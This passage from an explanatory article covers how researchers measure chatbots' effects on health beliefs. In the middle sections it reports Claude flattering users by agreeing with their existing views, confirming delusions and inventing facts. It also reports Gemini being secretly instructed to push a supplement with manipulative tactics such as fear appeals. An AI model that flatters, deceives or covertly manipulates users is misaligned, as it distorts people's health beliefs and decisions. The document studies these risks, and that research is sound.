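Dividing by a small share also magnifies errors. When 17% of people take up the offer, as in the hospital, an error of 1 point in the average becomes an error of about 6 points in the estimated effect of use.

The formula also works only if the offer affects people solely by getting them to use the chatbot. A weekly message that suggests asking about symptoms could break this condition by worrying people who never open the chatbot. A free subscription without reminders would be less likely to cause this problem. The estimate covers only people whose use depends on the offer. Someone who asks a chatbot about their heart every night would do so with or without a free subscription, so this design can't show how the chatbot affects them.

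### Looking for rare harm in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60% of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had other Claude models rate the conversations and summarize the patterns in them.

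The ratings covered each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. In conversations about healthcare and wellness, about 5% had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion. That 5% includes conversations in which people let Claude make decisions for them, and a conversation that could mislead someone doesn't always do so. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of these users left with a false belief about their health.

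Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted false beliefs, such as writing "you've opened my eyes" or acting on a false claim. They found such signs in about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%). They consider this a minimum, because people who have been misled often don't know it or don't return to mention it.

But a few mistakes by the rating software can also inflate the count of a problem this rare. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in 5,000 harmless conversations, those errors would make up about two-fifths of the 0.048%. When the researchers checked the severity ratings, more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

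Conversation logs are more informative than search logs because they include what users say they believe and how the chatbot responds. Among the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, the most common cause was Claude agreeing with what the user already thought. The second most common was Claude giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. Invented facts were rare, so a test that looked only for them would miss most of the problem.

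The logs contain no comparison group. A user who agrees with a false claim may have believed it for years, or might otherwise have found it through a search engine the same day. Sharma and colleagues also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone kept asking the same question in new chats.

Users' ratings are a poor substitute for measuring beliefs. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by expressing regret.

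Trials, by contrast, can establish causes but easily miss rare harm. If 1 in 2,100 conversations left someone with a false belief, a trial in which 1,000 people had one conversation each would probably include no such case.

### Telling a model to manipulate people

AI companies also test how well their models can manipulate people when instructed to. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since replaced, on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health.

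In the health experiments, people chose a concern, such as sleep, and read about two invented supplements. One worked better but had a higher risk of side effects. They rated their preference on a scale from 0 to 100, then either discussed the supplements with Gemini or read cards with reviews that favored one of them. Gemini had secret instructions to promote one supplement. One version of the instructions called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. The other included only the goal and a rule against deceiving anyone. Afterward, people rated their preference again. They could also give up part of a bonus payment for a trial supply, or ask to consult a health adviser.

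People who talked to the version of Gemini with manipulative instructions switched to the supplement it promoted more often than people who read the cards. The version without those instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference people already had. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people paid for a trial supply or asked for a consultation. The cards were more persuasive in health than in the other two subjects, which may partly explain Gemini's weaker results in health.

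Counting manipulative tactics would not have predicted how much a chatbot changed beliefs and behavior. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one such tactic when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't, yet the two versions had about the same effect. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed than those without. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy experiments, so frightening replies might have a different effect in conversations about health.

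The scoring discarded some information about how much beliefs changed. Someone who moved from 49 to 51 counted as having switched sides, while someone who moved from 5 to 45 did not. Neither supplement was the right choice, so the researchers could not calculate a change in accuracy. A test of deliberate manipulation also can't show how often an ordinary chatbot meant to help people misleads them.

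The test's use of real people is a major strength, because results from exam questions and simulated patients did not predict how well participants did in Bean and colleagues' study.

### A study of people with headaches

Researchers could recruit adults with a new headache and no warning signs that call for urgent care. They would first measure health anxiety and make sure that half the sample scored high. They would then randomly assign people to spend 15 minutes doing an unrelated task, searching the web without AI summaries, using a current chatbot or talking to a nurse by phone. Participants would ask their own questions.

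Right afterward, participants would estimate their chance of having a brain tumor, say how sure and how anxious they were, and report what they planned to do. A random half would also answer these questions beforehand. Doctors who didn't know which group each person was in would set a reference range for the risk, based on the records of people with similar headaches. The researchers would repeat the questions after a week and three months and, with permission, check medical records for appointments and scans.

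If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the researchers would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. If only a tenth of each group were anxious, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more among anxious people. To detect a 3-point difference among them, the researchers would need 700 anxious people and 700 others in each group, or 5,600 people across four groups. They would then have to weight anxious people by their share of the population when calculating overall averages.

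Nearly all of these headaches would be harmless, so a chatbot that reassured everyone would do well. Each participant should therefore also use their assigned tool to judge a written case describing either a harmless headache or a bleed around the brain.

After the first session, the researchers could give a random half of each group a free chatbot subscription for three months. With permission, they would link each person's conversations to see whether someone kept asking about the same headache in new chats. They should also save every reply and record the exact model, since results for one model may not hold for another. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that seven models outperformed standard campaign advertisements overall, but Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok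 the least. When a developer replaces the tested model, the researchers could repeat the 15-minute session with the new one without waiting another three months.

The researchers should decide before the study what would count as harm. The chatbot should fail if anxious users' estimates end up further from the reference than anxious searchers' estimates, or if more of its users than searchers think the bleed can wait, even if it brings the average estimate closer to the reference than search does.
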